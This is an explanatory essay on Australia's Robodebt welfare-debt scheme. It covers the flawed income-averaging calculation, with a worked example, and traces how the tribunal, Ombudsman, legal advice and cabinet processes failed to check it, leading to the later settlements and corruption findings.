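# Automated oversight of automated government decisions: Robodebt and the risk of recursive failure

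## What Robodebt was and how it calculated debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that used software between 2015 and 2019 to raise and recover debts from people who had received welfare payments. The software compared the earnings recipients had declared with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain the gap, the software divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights of the period and treated each share as income earned in that fortnight. This method, called income averaging, produced hundreds of thousands of debts with no basis in social security law, many of them for money people did not owe. The government stopped using this method in November 2019, days before the Federal Court made a declaration against it in a test case.

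Robodebt is a standard example of automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make an official decision or to do a step that in effect settles it. It also checked the welfare agency's past payments for mistakes, but the rule it used was flawed. The case is therefore relevant to the wider use of software by governments to review decisions that software has made. In recursive failure, a review shares the flaw of the decision it checks, so it adds confidence in that decision without finding the error, and further reviews of the same kind add more.

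### The departments and the data

Two federal departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits through its Centrelink program, and its staff devised and operated the debt process. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy. In its *Report*, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, traced the idea to DHS employees serving a new government that had made budget savings a priority. They took it to ministers in February 2015. By May it was in the federal budget, as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years (all sums are in Australian dollars), mostly from checking declared earnings. DHS became Services Australia in 2019, and later documents use that name.

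The Australian government was matching tax and welfare records before Robodebt. Employers withhold income tax under a system called Pay As You Go (PAYG) and report to the Australian Taxation Office what they paid each worker. In *Handling of personal information*, the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), dates the first trial match of these reports against welfare records to 2001 and the regular program to 2004. Glenn (2017) described the exchange in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* while he was acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Each year the Department of Human Services (DHS) compiled a file of everyone who had received income support, with names, dates of birth and past addresses. The tax office looked for the same people in its records and returned about six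 million matches, each with a confidence rating. DHS used the matches with the top three ratings.

The scheme began by matching identities reasonably carefully, but the two sets of records measured different things. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's payment depends on what they earned in each fortnight, because the payment is meant to help in the fortnights when money is short. The tax office works with annual amounts. Employers did not have to state the period of employment more precisely than the financial year, so a worker employed from July to September might appear in the data as employed from July to June. A mismatch could therefore result from undeclared earnings or just from an imprecise date.

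### What compliance officers did before

For years, DHS treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Data matching found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. According to Glenn, DHS ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk ones because it could not afford the staff to investigate the rest.

A compliance officer first checked the file and contacted the recipient, in case the gap had a simple explanation. If an overpayment still looked likely, the officer sent a legal notice requiring payslips or other proof. If the recipient's answer did not settle the matter, the officer used statutory powers to obtain the employer's payroll records, which showed pay for each fortnight, and typed those amounts into a debt calculator. The officer then raised a debt only if the figures showed one. To add a 10 per cent recovery fee, the officer also had to be satisfied that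 the person had refused or failed to provide information about their income, or had knowingly or recklessly failed to declare it.

This procedure already allowed averaging as a last resort. DHS guidelines let an officer spread the annual figure over the debt period only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted". The royal commission added that officers had often used averaging when the recipient agreed that the average matched their real pay.

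Robodebt kept the data matching and the income averaging but removed most of the steps between them. DHS no longer ranked discrepancies to pick out the worst, no longer sent legal notices, and in most cases no longer asked employers for payroll records. Those steps were expensive, but they also produced the evidence. The argument for removing them was that about 280,000 discrepancies a year went unexamined, and some of these must have been real overpayments. The royal commission considered this reasoning weak. A discrepancy was not in itself a debt, and the 20,000 files that officers had reviewed each year were the worst ones, so they had probably already yielded most of the recoverable money.

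### From the letter to the debt

*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people referred to it by the royal commission, outlines the new process. DHS took the recipient's annual income from the tax office and averaged it over the fortnights of the year. It then calculated how far the average exceeded the income the person had declared for a given fortnight, and invited the person to rebut the inference that they had under-reported. If the person failed to rebut it, DHS demanded repayment.

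In the online version, which DHS called the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), software opened each case and sent a letter, with the tax office data attached, to the recipient's online government account or last address on file. The recipient had 21 days to go online and "confirm" the income. Many of these people had stopped receiving benefits years earlier and had moved house since. Until 20 January 2017, the letter did not include a telephone number for the compliance team. The royal commission found that DHS staff had deliberately left it out so that people would have to respond online.

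Recipients who logged on could correct the data or enter their earnings for each fortnight, and had to declare the entries true under a warning of criminal penalties. They now had to do the fact-finding that had been an officer's job. DHS's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme reached back about five years. Some employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful. Many recipients who did respond saw a correct annual total and confirmed it. Nobody had warned them that the software would then spread that total across the employer's stated period and raise a debt based on the result.

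If the recipient also ignored a reminder letter, or left some fortnights blank, the software filled the empty fortnights with the average. It then calculated a debt and generated a notice that did not explain the sum. It automatically added the 10 per cent fee if the person had not been in touch or had reported no personal difficulty in declaring income. DHS then used its usual recovery methods. It deducted instalments from current benefits, required former recipients to enter repayment arrangements, referred people who did not answer to debt collectors, and could take a debtor's tax refund.

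Australian law offered several ways to question such a debt. In an internal review, an officer of the agency that made the decision reconsiders it. In a merits review, a tribunal (at that time the Administrative Appeals Tribunal) reconsiders the facts and the law and can replace the decision with its own. In a judicial review, a court rules on whether the decision was lawful. An ombudsman investigates how agencies treat the public, either after a complaint or on the ombudsman's own initiative, and makes recommendations that the agency may decline. An audit examines an agency's accounts, systems or performance against a set standard and reports the findings. Internal, merits and judicial reviews begin only when somebody applies, and they start from that person's case. They can therefore leave a systemic error in place, meaning an error in a rule, data source or program that repeats in every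 case it affects. For example, an officer can cancel one wrong debt without changing the rule that produced it.

### The averaging calculation

A simplified example shows how the method creates a debt that the person does not owe. A person earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. The job then ends, and for the next 13 fortnights the person earns nothing, reports no income, and receives the full payment. Suppose a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight (the free area) before the payment falls, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents.

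The employer reports $13,000 for the year. The calculation divides this by 26 and assigns $500 to every fortnight, including those in which the person had no work. On an income of $500, the payment should fall by half of $400, or $200. The person received the full payment, so the calculation shows an overpayment of $200 in each of the 13 benefit fortnights, or $2,600 in total. The automatic fee would bring the demand to $2,860. The true debt is zero, because the person earned nothing in those fortnights and every declaration was accurate. The calculation also understates income by $500 in each of the 13 working fortnights, but this doesn't offset the supposed overpayment because the person claimed nothing then.

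In general terms, let *r(x)* be the amount by which the payment should fall at a fortnightly income of *x*. If *a* is the average and *e* is what the person really earned in a given fortnight, averaging misstates the correct payment for that fortnight by

*r(a) − r(e)*.

In the example this is *r*(500) − *r*(0), or $200. The error is zero in every fortnight, whatever the free area and the rate of reduction, only if *e* always equals *a*, which requires the person to earn the same amount every fortnight. Someone who earned a steady $500 would have declared $500, received $200 less, and owed nothing under either method. For someone whose earnings varied, the result would be correct only by chance, for instance if their earnings stayed inside the free area all year, so that neither the average nor the real figures would reduce the payment.

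Averaging could also err in the recipient's favour. Suppose the same worker had drawn the full payment all year and declared none of the $13,000. The true overpayment would be $450 in each of the 13 working fortnights, or $5,850. Averaging gives $200 in each of 26 fortnights, or $5,200, which understates the debt by $650. Glenn noted that some people with fluctuating income did benefit from averaging, while in other cases it overstated the debt. It most reliably disadvantaged people like the worker in the first example, who worked for part of the year, claimed for the rest and reported everything honestly.

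The software applied some rules meant to allow for varied circumstances, and it averaged income over the employer's stated period, which was not always a full year. The size of the error therefore also depended on the dates the employer supplied. If the employer in the first example had reported the exact 13 fortnights of work, the software would have assigned $1,000 to each of them and nothing to the others, and no debt would have appeared. But even exact dates could not prevent errors for a casual worker whose shifts changed from week to week within the job.

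DHS and DSS could have known how rarely the assumption of steady income held. Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law and former tribunal member, said in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that departmental data showed stable fortnightly earnings for only 7 per cent of clients. The mistake was so plain that Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote about the scheme in 2017, at first thought "Centrelink couldn't possibly have done that," as he later recalled for Austaxpolicy.

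### How the scheme changed between phases

Robodebt was a series of programs under different names, which Services Australia lists as stages of a single Income Compliance Program. The amount of human work varied a good deal between stages. The dates of the main stages come from Glenn and from his successor's report, *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021).

| Phase | Start | What staff did |
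|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2015 | Averaged the earnings and calculated debts, before or during telephone calls, for 2,600 people |
| Manual interim process | July 2015 | Took calls from recipients and calculated debts by hand in about 100,000 cases |
| Online Compliance Intervention | July 2016 for 1,000 cases, September 2016 in full | Dealt mainly with evidence that the software had rejected |
| Employment Income Confirmation | February 2017 | Answered a helpline and took over disputed or complicated cases |
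| Check and Update Past Income | October 2018 | Supported a redesigned online system; averaging without other proof continued until November 2019 |

DHS considered the pilot's results encouraging. Nearly 70 per cent of the cases ended in a debt, the average debt was about $2,546, and few people appealed. These results did not show whether the debts were correct. Staff had calculated them by spreading the tax office figure over the fortnights, so the high rate of debts was partly a result of the method being tested. Reviewing officers had finished eight of the 45 appeals when DHS wrote up the results, and in seven they had changed the debt or set it aside, mostly because of small miscalculations. Eight cases are too few to give an error rate, but they were the only ones in which someone outside the pilot had checked the calculation.

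The pilot's response rates did predict what followed. Only 40 per cent of recipients contacted DHS after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax office's figures. On those proportions, about four in five people would have a debt calculated from the matched data instead of payslips. DHS's own count, which the royal commission published, shows that 76 per cent of people in the OCI, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging by late January 2017.

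In the manual interim process, recipients who responded spoke to an officer. Glenn thought the project team had missed how much this mattered, because an officer could listen to an explanation, use judgement and enter the data correctly. But when no proof arrived, the officer averaged the annual figure by hand, just as the software later would. Officers no longer had the task of asking employers for payroll records, and without those records they had nothing to check the average against. Officers following the same rule as the software raised thousands of the unlawful debts, so the absence of people does not explain the whole failure.

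The fully online phase also removed the conversation with recipients. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) cites the royal commission's finding that under the OCI no person played a "meaningful" part in calculating debts or notifying people of them. A compliance officer saw a case if the software could not accept what a recipient had entered. If the recipient did not respond, the software did not flag the case, so the cases with the least evidence were the most likely to go from letter to debt notice without anyone reading them.

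DHS launched this version in haste. According to the royal commission, the department had not properly evaluated the pilot or the manual process, and had put off user testing of the screens until 2017. The system sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, and it counted wages twice when it failed to recognise two versions of an employer's name as the same business. These were ordinary software faults that engineers could find and fix, whereas averaging was part of the intended design.

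From February 2017 DHS returned staff to parts of the process. It sent first letters by registered mail, allowed 28 days from receipt, accepted bank statements in place of payslips, and tried to telephone people who had not finished the online steps. A case now went to an officer if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment. The department had also found that far fewer people could manage the online system than it had planned for, and it took on many temporary and labour-hire staff to handle the enquiries. These changes made the scheme easier to deal with, but a person who sent in no evidence still received a debt based on the average.

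### The scale of the scheme

DHS officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, only some of which led to a debt. From September 2016 the software sent out up to 20,000 notification letters a week, each of which opened a case. Accounts of Robodebt often mistakenly describe both figures as numbers of debts. DHS told Glenn that it expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in the financial year 2016–17, nearly forty times the old annual number of reviews. During 2016 it sent OCI debt notices to 126,571 people.

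Robodebt raised a total of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, according to the royal commission's report, cited in Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026). The government repaid or wrote off $1.751 billion. Carney puts the total cost of redress at $2.4 billion, including a further settlement in 2025.

Other published counts differ by more than 100,000 people. In *Accountability and justice* (2022), a Senate committee estimated that about 433,000 Australians had illegitimate debts. The Independent reported more than 440,000 people, and Australia's Prime Minister spoke in 2023 of more than 500,000 victims. A smaller figure, 381,000, covers people the government owed refunds because they had repaid some or all of an averaged debt.

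The counts differ partly because they cover different things: people or debts, every debt in the program or only the averaged ones, everyone who received a demand or only those who paid. The other reason is that DHS had never marked on a person's file whether a debt rested on averaging. When the government stopped the practice, staff had to open the files and judge from the pattern of recorded earnings how each debt had been calculated, with a long run of identical fortnights indicating averaging. Manthorpe reports that the government announced in May 2020 that it had found about 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and that by August the number had risen to 525,648, roughly 70 per cent of all debts in the program. The August figure excludes debts the agency had already cancelled or waived. It is easily confused with Carney's 526,000, which counts people.

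An agency that cannot list the decisions its rule has affected will also struggle to notice that the rule is wrong. Manthorpe criticised the missing marker mainly because it slowed the refunds and left staff collecting debts that the government already considered legally unsound. A marker from the start would also have let DHS compare averaged debts with those based on payslips while the scheme was running.

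### The royal commission

A royal commission is Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, independent of the government that appoints it and able to compel evidence. The government elected in May 2022 had promised one on Robodebt. It set up the commission on 18 August 2022 and appointed Catherine Holmes, a former Chief Justice of Queensland, to lead it. Her terms of reference, as summarised in the commission's report, covered who had established, designed and implemented the scheme, and how and why. They also covered the use of outside debt collectors, the harm to people and the economic costs, and how the government had handled warnings, complaints and legal challenges.

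The commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours of hearings and received 1,099 submissions. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents in response to the commission's notices. Because direct testimony about the central decisions was scarce, Holmes had to reconstruct much of what happened from emails and briefing papers, which her report quotes at length. She delivered the report on 7 July 2023, in three volumes with 57 recommendations, along with a sealed chapter that referred individuals to other authorities.

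Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes had no doubt that income averaging did not follow the Social Security Act's method of calculating income and often produced wrong results. Some recipients had probably been overpaid, and irregular earnings were hard to declare accurately. But nobody could say how many of the debts payslips would have confirmed, or how many were worth more than the cost of collecting them, because the Department of Human Services had stopped gathering the evidence needed to tell. She concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

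Holmes wrote in her preface that she had expected to uncover how so unreliable a method became part of a government debt program, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. She thought one of the most disheartening was the failure of the institutions that might have checked it. The Ombudsman, the tribunal, the privacy regulator and the office that coordinates the government's legal services were all in place throughout, but none of them hindered the scheme.

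## Why the institutional checks did not stop Robodebt

Officials deceived some of the bodies that might have stopped Robodebt and kept the scheme's legal weakness from others. Some bodies had enough information and power to object but did not. Most of the bodies relied on DHS or DSS, the two departments behind the scheme, for information about it.

### Legal advice and the cabinet process

Government lawyers identified the flaw before the scheme began. In late 2014 DHS raised the idea with DSS, which asked its in-house lawyers for an opinion. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the lawyers said averaging might not be consistent with the legislation because the statutory formulas for calculating payments used a person's actual fortnightly income. DSS policy staff gave similar advice and added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

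DHS officials disclosed the problem at first. When they put the idea to ministers in a February 2015 minute, they wrote that DSS believed the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the minute on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary legislation. The bill would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had been paid years earlier. Holmes thought it would certainly have met opposition in parliament and among the public.

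By 3 March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that left out the warning and did not mention averaging. They wrote that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how DHS assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for payment integrity, had told two DSS officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that averaging would be central to it. One of the two later recalled that DHS presented a "revised" proposal along these lines at a meeting on 27 February, and DSS dropped its objection.

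Holmes did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had really changed. DHS still intended to carry out 866,857 reviews and still expected gross savings of $1.1 billion, compared with $1.2 billion in the February minute. The estimate would hardly have stayed so high if DHS had abandoned its method of calculating most debts.

The Expenditure Review Committee, the group of cabinet ministers that approves spending before each budget, was the next body that could have caught the problem. Departments had to declare on a checklist whether a proposal needed legislation, and a departmental secretary certified the answer. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the ministers worked from summaries prepared by the Department of Finance and usually paid little attention to the attached proposals. They met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks,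 and the social services portfolio alone sent them 51 proposals. They approved Robodebt on 25 March 2015.

The two inquiries disagree about Morrison's part in this. In a chapter that stayed sealed until 2026, the royal commission found that he had been warned that averaging was contrary to the law and had done nothing to ensure the departments prepared legislation. It raised the possibility that he knew the proposal was misleading or had dishonestly avoided asking. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected this, considering it unlikely that a minister working at that pace would have noticed the inconsistency between the minute and the proposal. In a statement quoted in AAP's *Grossly disappointing*, Morrison said he had followed the advice he received and that the "departmental advice and warranties provided to ministers were wrong".

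The anti-corruption commission also argued that a question from Morrison would probably not have helped. His question would have gone to the secretary of DSS, then to a deputy secretary, and then to one of the two officials Withnell had misled. The answer would have been that DSS now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. Each person relied on somebody closer to DHS and nobody examined the law again, so the extra approvals made the proposal look safer without adding evidence that it was lawful.

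### Internal review and the missing "decision"

Once the scheme was running, people who disputed a debt had to start with internal review at DHS, which should catch mistakes in individual cases without the delay of a tribunal hearing. Carney describes two stages. First, the original decision-maker reconsidered the case, a step that DHS required but the legislation did not. Then an authorised review officer carried out the review that the law required before anyone could go to the tribunal. DHS allowed 49 days for this, but it could take far longer.

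Reconsideration by the original decision-maker made little sense if software had raised the debt. A DSS official's notes of a meeting on 16 January 2017 record that the Ombudsman's staff asked how this stage worked when a computer had made the "decision".

Authorised review officers were people, and could accept payslips or correct an employer's dates. But to reject averaging itself, they needed to know that it was unlawful, and even the head of their section did not know this. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, told the royal commission that she had never read a major 2017 tribunal ruling against the debts. Nobody knows how many averaged debts internal reviewers upheld, because DHS had not marked those debts and, as Carney notes, it was not feasible to identify them by hand among the internal review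 files.

Some people could not get a review started. In Australian law the right to review depends on a "decision", which the High Court held in *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990) generally means the final result of a process, not the steps leading to it. Citing evidence that Louise Macleod of the Ombudsman's office gave to the royal commission, Carney reports that DHS deliberately refused to make this final decision, and delayed making it when people pressed for one. Until DHS made a formal decision, it did not have to tell people about their review rights, and they could keep arguing with DHS but could not take the matter to the tribunal.

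### The tribunal

On paper, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was the best placed of the checks. Its members were independent of DHS, could reconsider facts and law, and heard social security cases free of charge. Many of them also found the flaw. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), the tribunal's president cites royal commission figures showing that members at its first tier made 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioning the use of averaging to prove a debt. In about 114 others, they accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. They doubted the method in roughly four out of five of these rulings. This is not an error rate for the whole scheme, because people who took a case to the tribunal were not a random sample of debtors.

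Carney gives a lower figure of about 210 first-tier rulings that the scheme was unlawful. The two counts seem to measure different things. Only some of Kyrou's 431 decisions held averaged debts to be unlawful, while in others the member simply was not satisfied that a particular debt was accurate. The government did not appeal against any of the rulings in either count.

Carney made one of the earliest of these rulings himself, in March 2017, as a tribunal member. Kyrou describes the case. Carney used a statutory power to make the department answer specific questions of law, and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney set the debt decision aside because averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. The department's lawyers concluded that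 they had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but the department did not tell the tribunal about it in later cases. Holmes found that it should have done so under the government's duty to act as a model litigant, which requires fair dealing with opponents in legal proceedings.

A ruling like Carney's helped one applicant but had almost no further effect. First-tier hearings were private, and only the applicant attended. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier reasons, so the next applicant could not find them, and the next member might not know that a colleague had already decided the same point. DHS carried out the tribunal's order in the individual case, usually by getting better evidence of the person's income, but kept averaging everyone else's income.

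An appeal would have changed this, because at the second tier both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision. Carney argues that the government avoided appeals because it would have had to apply an adverse ruling at that tier to the whole scheme. A departmental document supports him. In May 2018 the department received a recommendation not to appeal one ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach.

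The Social Security (Administration) Act requires the secretary of DSS to apply government policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. DHS had also agreed to refer decisions to DSS if they involved a significant error of law or an important policy question. The royal commission found that the averaging decisions met these criteria. If DHS thought they were wrong, it should have referred them for a possible appeal instead of ignoring them. Kyrou adds that the secretary did not hear about the adverse decisions and so could not take them into account.

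DHS justified its position by pointing out, correctly, that not every tribunal member had rejected averaging, as the 114 decisions show. But DHS could have resolved the disagreement by appealing, and it chose not to. The tribunal had enough information to find the error. It failed as a check on the scheme because DHS controlled what happened after each ruling and kept the issue away from the tier that could have settled it in public.

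The Administrative Review Council, which monitored federal administrative law, might also have noticed the pattern. Holmes concluded that it could have followed the first-tier decisions, investigated the department's conduct and reported to the Attorney-General. But the government stopped funding the council in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou thinks a working council would probably have publicly recommended ending the scheme, though it would have had no power to end it.

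### How few debts reached the tribunal

Carney estimates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached external review. He divided the number of tribunal cases that the royal commission's staff identified by the scheme's 794,000 debts. His ratio implies about 400 cases, which officials had to find by searching the files by hand.

The result depends on which cases and which debts one counts. Dividing the published totals gives these ratios:

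| Tribunal rulings counted | Out of all 794,000 debts | Out of the 525,648 debts known to rest on averaging |
|---|---|---|
| About 210 that held the scheme unlawful (Carney) | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 431 that questioned averaging (Kyrou) | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,200 |
| About 545 that either questioned or accepted averaging (Kyrou) | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 960 |

These ratios are approximate, partly because one application could concern several debts, but even the highest is only about 0.1 per cent. If all those rulings had favoured the applicants, case-by-case review would still have left more than 99.8 per cent of averaged debts in place.

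Carney attributes the low number to the effort of getting through internal review, the narrow legal meaning of a decision, and the government's tactics. According to the royal commission, a person also needed some idea of how DHS had calculated a debt in order to challenge it, but this was virtually impossible to work out from the documents DHS provided.

### The Commonwealth Ombudsman

The Ombudsman could investigate the whole system without waiting for an individual applicant. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, says he raised concerns about Robodebt with the office as early as 2016. Its staff also identified the right question early. In January 2017, after DHS told them that averaging was nothing new, they made a note to ask which provision of the legislation allowed it. On 11 January the Ombudsman announced an investigation on his own initiative.

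Senior DSS officials held a telephone conference with DHS on Sunday 15 January to prepare for a meeting with the Ombudsman's staff the next day. Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she was surprised to hear on the call that DHS was using averaging as a last resort, because she had believed that DHS accepted DSS's objections to it. The DSS officials who met the Ombudsman's staff the next day did not mention the 2014 legal advice.

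Also on 16 January, a DSS official called one of the department's lawyers. The lawyer recalled hearing that the department needed some legal justification for raising a debt from whatever income information it had. That afternoon she told her supervisor by email that "we can make an argument to support the position discussed". Two days later, the official asked in writing whether averaging was lawful as a last resort. The next day, DSS staff drafted briefing points stating that senior officials were comfortable the process was lawful.

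The lawyer formally advised that DHS could use averaged income as a last resort if a person had been given a chance to provide information and hadn't. She cited no legislation or cases. The royal commission described this advice as "cover" for the department and, in its sealed chapter, it attributed her wrong conclusion partly to pressure on her. DSS sent the 2017 advice to the Ombudsman without the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman then asked for any advice DSS had given before February 2015 on the need for legislation, so senior officials had to produce the 2014 advice too.

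They explained the contradiction by telling him that DHS had since changed the scheme to let recipients correct the tax office's figures. Holmes rejected this explanation for two reasons. DHS had always planned to let people correct the figures, so this was not a change. And a chance to correct an average does not make the average evidence of what a person earned. According to the sealed chapter, officials deliberately withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the proposal was the same.

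The Ombudsman was deceived, but he also had reason for doubt, because he held two contradictory opinions from one department and the newer one cited no law. He still decided not to question in his report whether the legislation allowed averaging. DHS staff contributed a good deal to the report's text. In April 2017 he reported many technical faults, but concluded that the system's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements" and produced accurate debts from the information available.

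The report weakened other checks. Ministers and officials used it as proof that Robodebt was lawful when answering journalists, opposition politicians, welfare organisations, academics and a Senate committee that had criticised the scheme. In 2018 the Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again. DHS replied that it used the best evidence available and averaged only if people had not supplied their own. It then persuaded him to leave the question out of his 2019 follow-up report. Carney notes the royal commission's finding that the Ombudsman's office had a culture of "keeping in with government" and did not use strong powers it already had.

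### Later advice, legal coordination and privacy

Departments controlled legal advice through the questions they asked and through what they did with the answers. In mid-2018 DHS sent DSS a tribunal ruling against averaging, in which the tribunal member had relied on an article by Carney. DSS sought advice from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, which sent a draft in August concluding that the government could not determine a person's entitlement by averaging employers' figures. Holmes thought DSS should then have suspended averaging or at least asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. The Solicitor-General gave the same answer 13 months later.

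DHS hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help fix the scheme's operations. PwC prepared a critical report, but it also remained unfinished, and the department never received it. The royal commission found in its sealed chapter that Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of DHS, had told PwC not to provide the report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission required PwC to hand over any record of such an instruction, but none of the eight documents the firm produced contained one. The anti-corruption commission cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct.

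The Office of Legal Services Coordination might have learned about the dispute over averaging. It oversees the rules under which federal agencies must report significant legal issues and share certain advice with one another. But the office depended on agencies to recognise and report those issues. Holmes called it ineffective as a check on Robodebt. The royal commission recommended that the office have adequate resources, give agencies more help with reporting, and keep written records of its substantive inquiries and the agencies' answers.

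Holmes also thought the privacy regulator, the OAIC, was ineffective. The OAIC was responsible for overseeing how DHS and the tax office exchanged and used personal information, whereas the legality of averaging was mainly a question of social security law. The data matching itself deserved scrutiny. As late as 2023, the royal commission recommended that the government obtain legal advice on whether the whole exchange between the two agencies was lawful, and that the agencies document every step of it.

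Parliamentary committees could question officials in public and publish what they found. Carney argues that they lacked the expert submissions and the staff to uncover the legal flaw. The government also kept the details of the method secret and could cite the Ombudsman's report in its defence. A Senate committee made findings against the scheme but could not compel the government to change it.

### Amato and the settlements

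Two applications to the Federal Court in 2019 ended the use of averaging, though the government nearly avoided a ruling there as well. In the first case, *Masterton*, lawyers from the Australian Government Solicitor's office told DHS in March that averaging could not accurately assess the applicant's income because she had not earned a steady amount, and that no law allowed the department to assume she had. DHS could defend averaging and obtain a ruling, or it could recalculate the debt from other evidence, reduce it to zero and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate, as it had done after losing at the tribunal.

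However, DHS also followed the same lawyers' suggestion to seek an opinion from the Solicitor-General. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt unless further evidence showed that the person had earned a consistent income over exactly the period the employer had reported. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*. On 19 November the responsible minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data. On 27 November Justice Davies made orders, including a declaration that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Unlike the first-tier rulings, the declaration was public and concerned the method itself, so it undermined every debt based on averaging alone.

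Judicial review was slow. Carney contrasts it with *Green v Daniels* (1977), a High Court challenge to the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefits over the summer before the next school year, which took only months. He also points out that *Amato* was decided on the ground of illegality. If parliament had authorised the same faulty calculation, the court would not have had this ground for intervening, and Carney doubts that the checks in place at the time would have ended such a scheme without a change of government.

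Recipients started a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. Six months later the Solicitor-General told the government that it could not defeat the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself, which was one part of the case. The government then promised to refund averaged debts that people had paid and cancel those they had not. The refunds came to $746 million. The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. In his 2021 judgment, Justice Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration".

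Evidence from the royal commission led the recipients to reopen the litigation. According to an account of the appeal on the blog North Coast Voices, they had settled without seeing documents suggesting that some senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The government had withheld many of these documents as legally privileged, but it could not claim that privilege before the royal commission. The recipients sought to have the first settlement set aside so they could bring new claims, including misfeasance in public office, the deliberate misuse of official power. Carney reports a further settlement in 2025 costing $548.5 million. The Federal Court approved this settlement, which added $475 million to the original compensation, on 23 June 2026.

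### What happened to the individuals

When Holmes delivered her report in July 2023, she referred parts of it to the Australian Public Service Commission, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Australian Federal Police and the president of the law society in the Australian Capital Territory (The New Daily, *‘Gross betrayal’*, 2023).

The anti-corruption commission received the names of six people and decided in April 2024 not to investigate any of them. After complaints, an independent inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and recommended an investigation. The investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner who had not taken part in the earlier decision, and 39 witnesses gave evidence in private.

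The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading DSS officials in 2015, and that Wilson had done so by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Morrison, Campbell, former senior DSS official Catherine Halbert, and former DHS chief counsel Annette Musolino. The royal commission had found that Musolino dishonestly held back advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018.

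The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of the most important admissions came from its own hearings, where witnesses had to answer questions, and a criminal court could not admit them. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reported that the Attorney-General told parliament every investigation arising from the royal commission had finished. The government then released the sealed chapter, which it had kept secret to protect any future trial.

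### Software or public service culture

Researchers agree on most of the harm Robodebt did, but disagree about how much of it to blame on automation. Carney describes the scheme as little more than the full automation of an existing data match, achieved by removing human investigation and oversight. On this account, the main mistake was removing the compliance officers who used to find out what a person had earned. Some researchers who study how people and technical systems interact place the fault earlier, in a development process that left out the people who would have to use the system.

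In a 2025 article that Carney cites, subtitled *Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure*, the sociologist Paul Henman attributes the scheme to a public service too eager to please ministers. He took the phrase "overly responsive" from Podger's *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), an expert report on the duties of public servants and their relations with ministers. If Henman is right, a department with the same habits could have done similar damage with another tool, and putting staff back into the process would not have been enough. The social theorist Robert van Krieken makes a related argument about "systemic, wilful ignorance" in the relationship between law, bureaucracy and politics.

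The history of the checks supports Henman's explanation of why the scheme lasted. People, not software, rewrote the cabinet proposal, misled the Ombudsman and decided against an appeal. The manual phase of 2015 and 2016 also supports his explanation, because officers told to average did so by hand. The National Anti-Corruption Commission gives a less sinister explanation for part of this conduct: "profound ignorance of social security law" in the DHS compliance branch, an unrealistic timetable and heavy pressure from a senior manager. In 2021, Justice Murphy also thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy, but he wrote before the royal commission and the later findings of deliberate deception.

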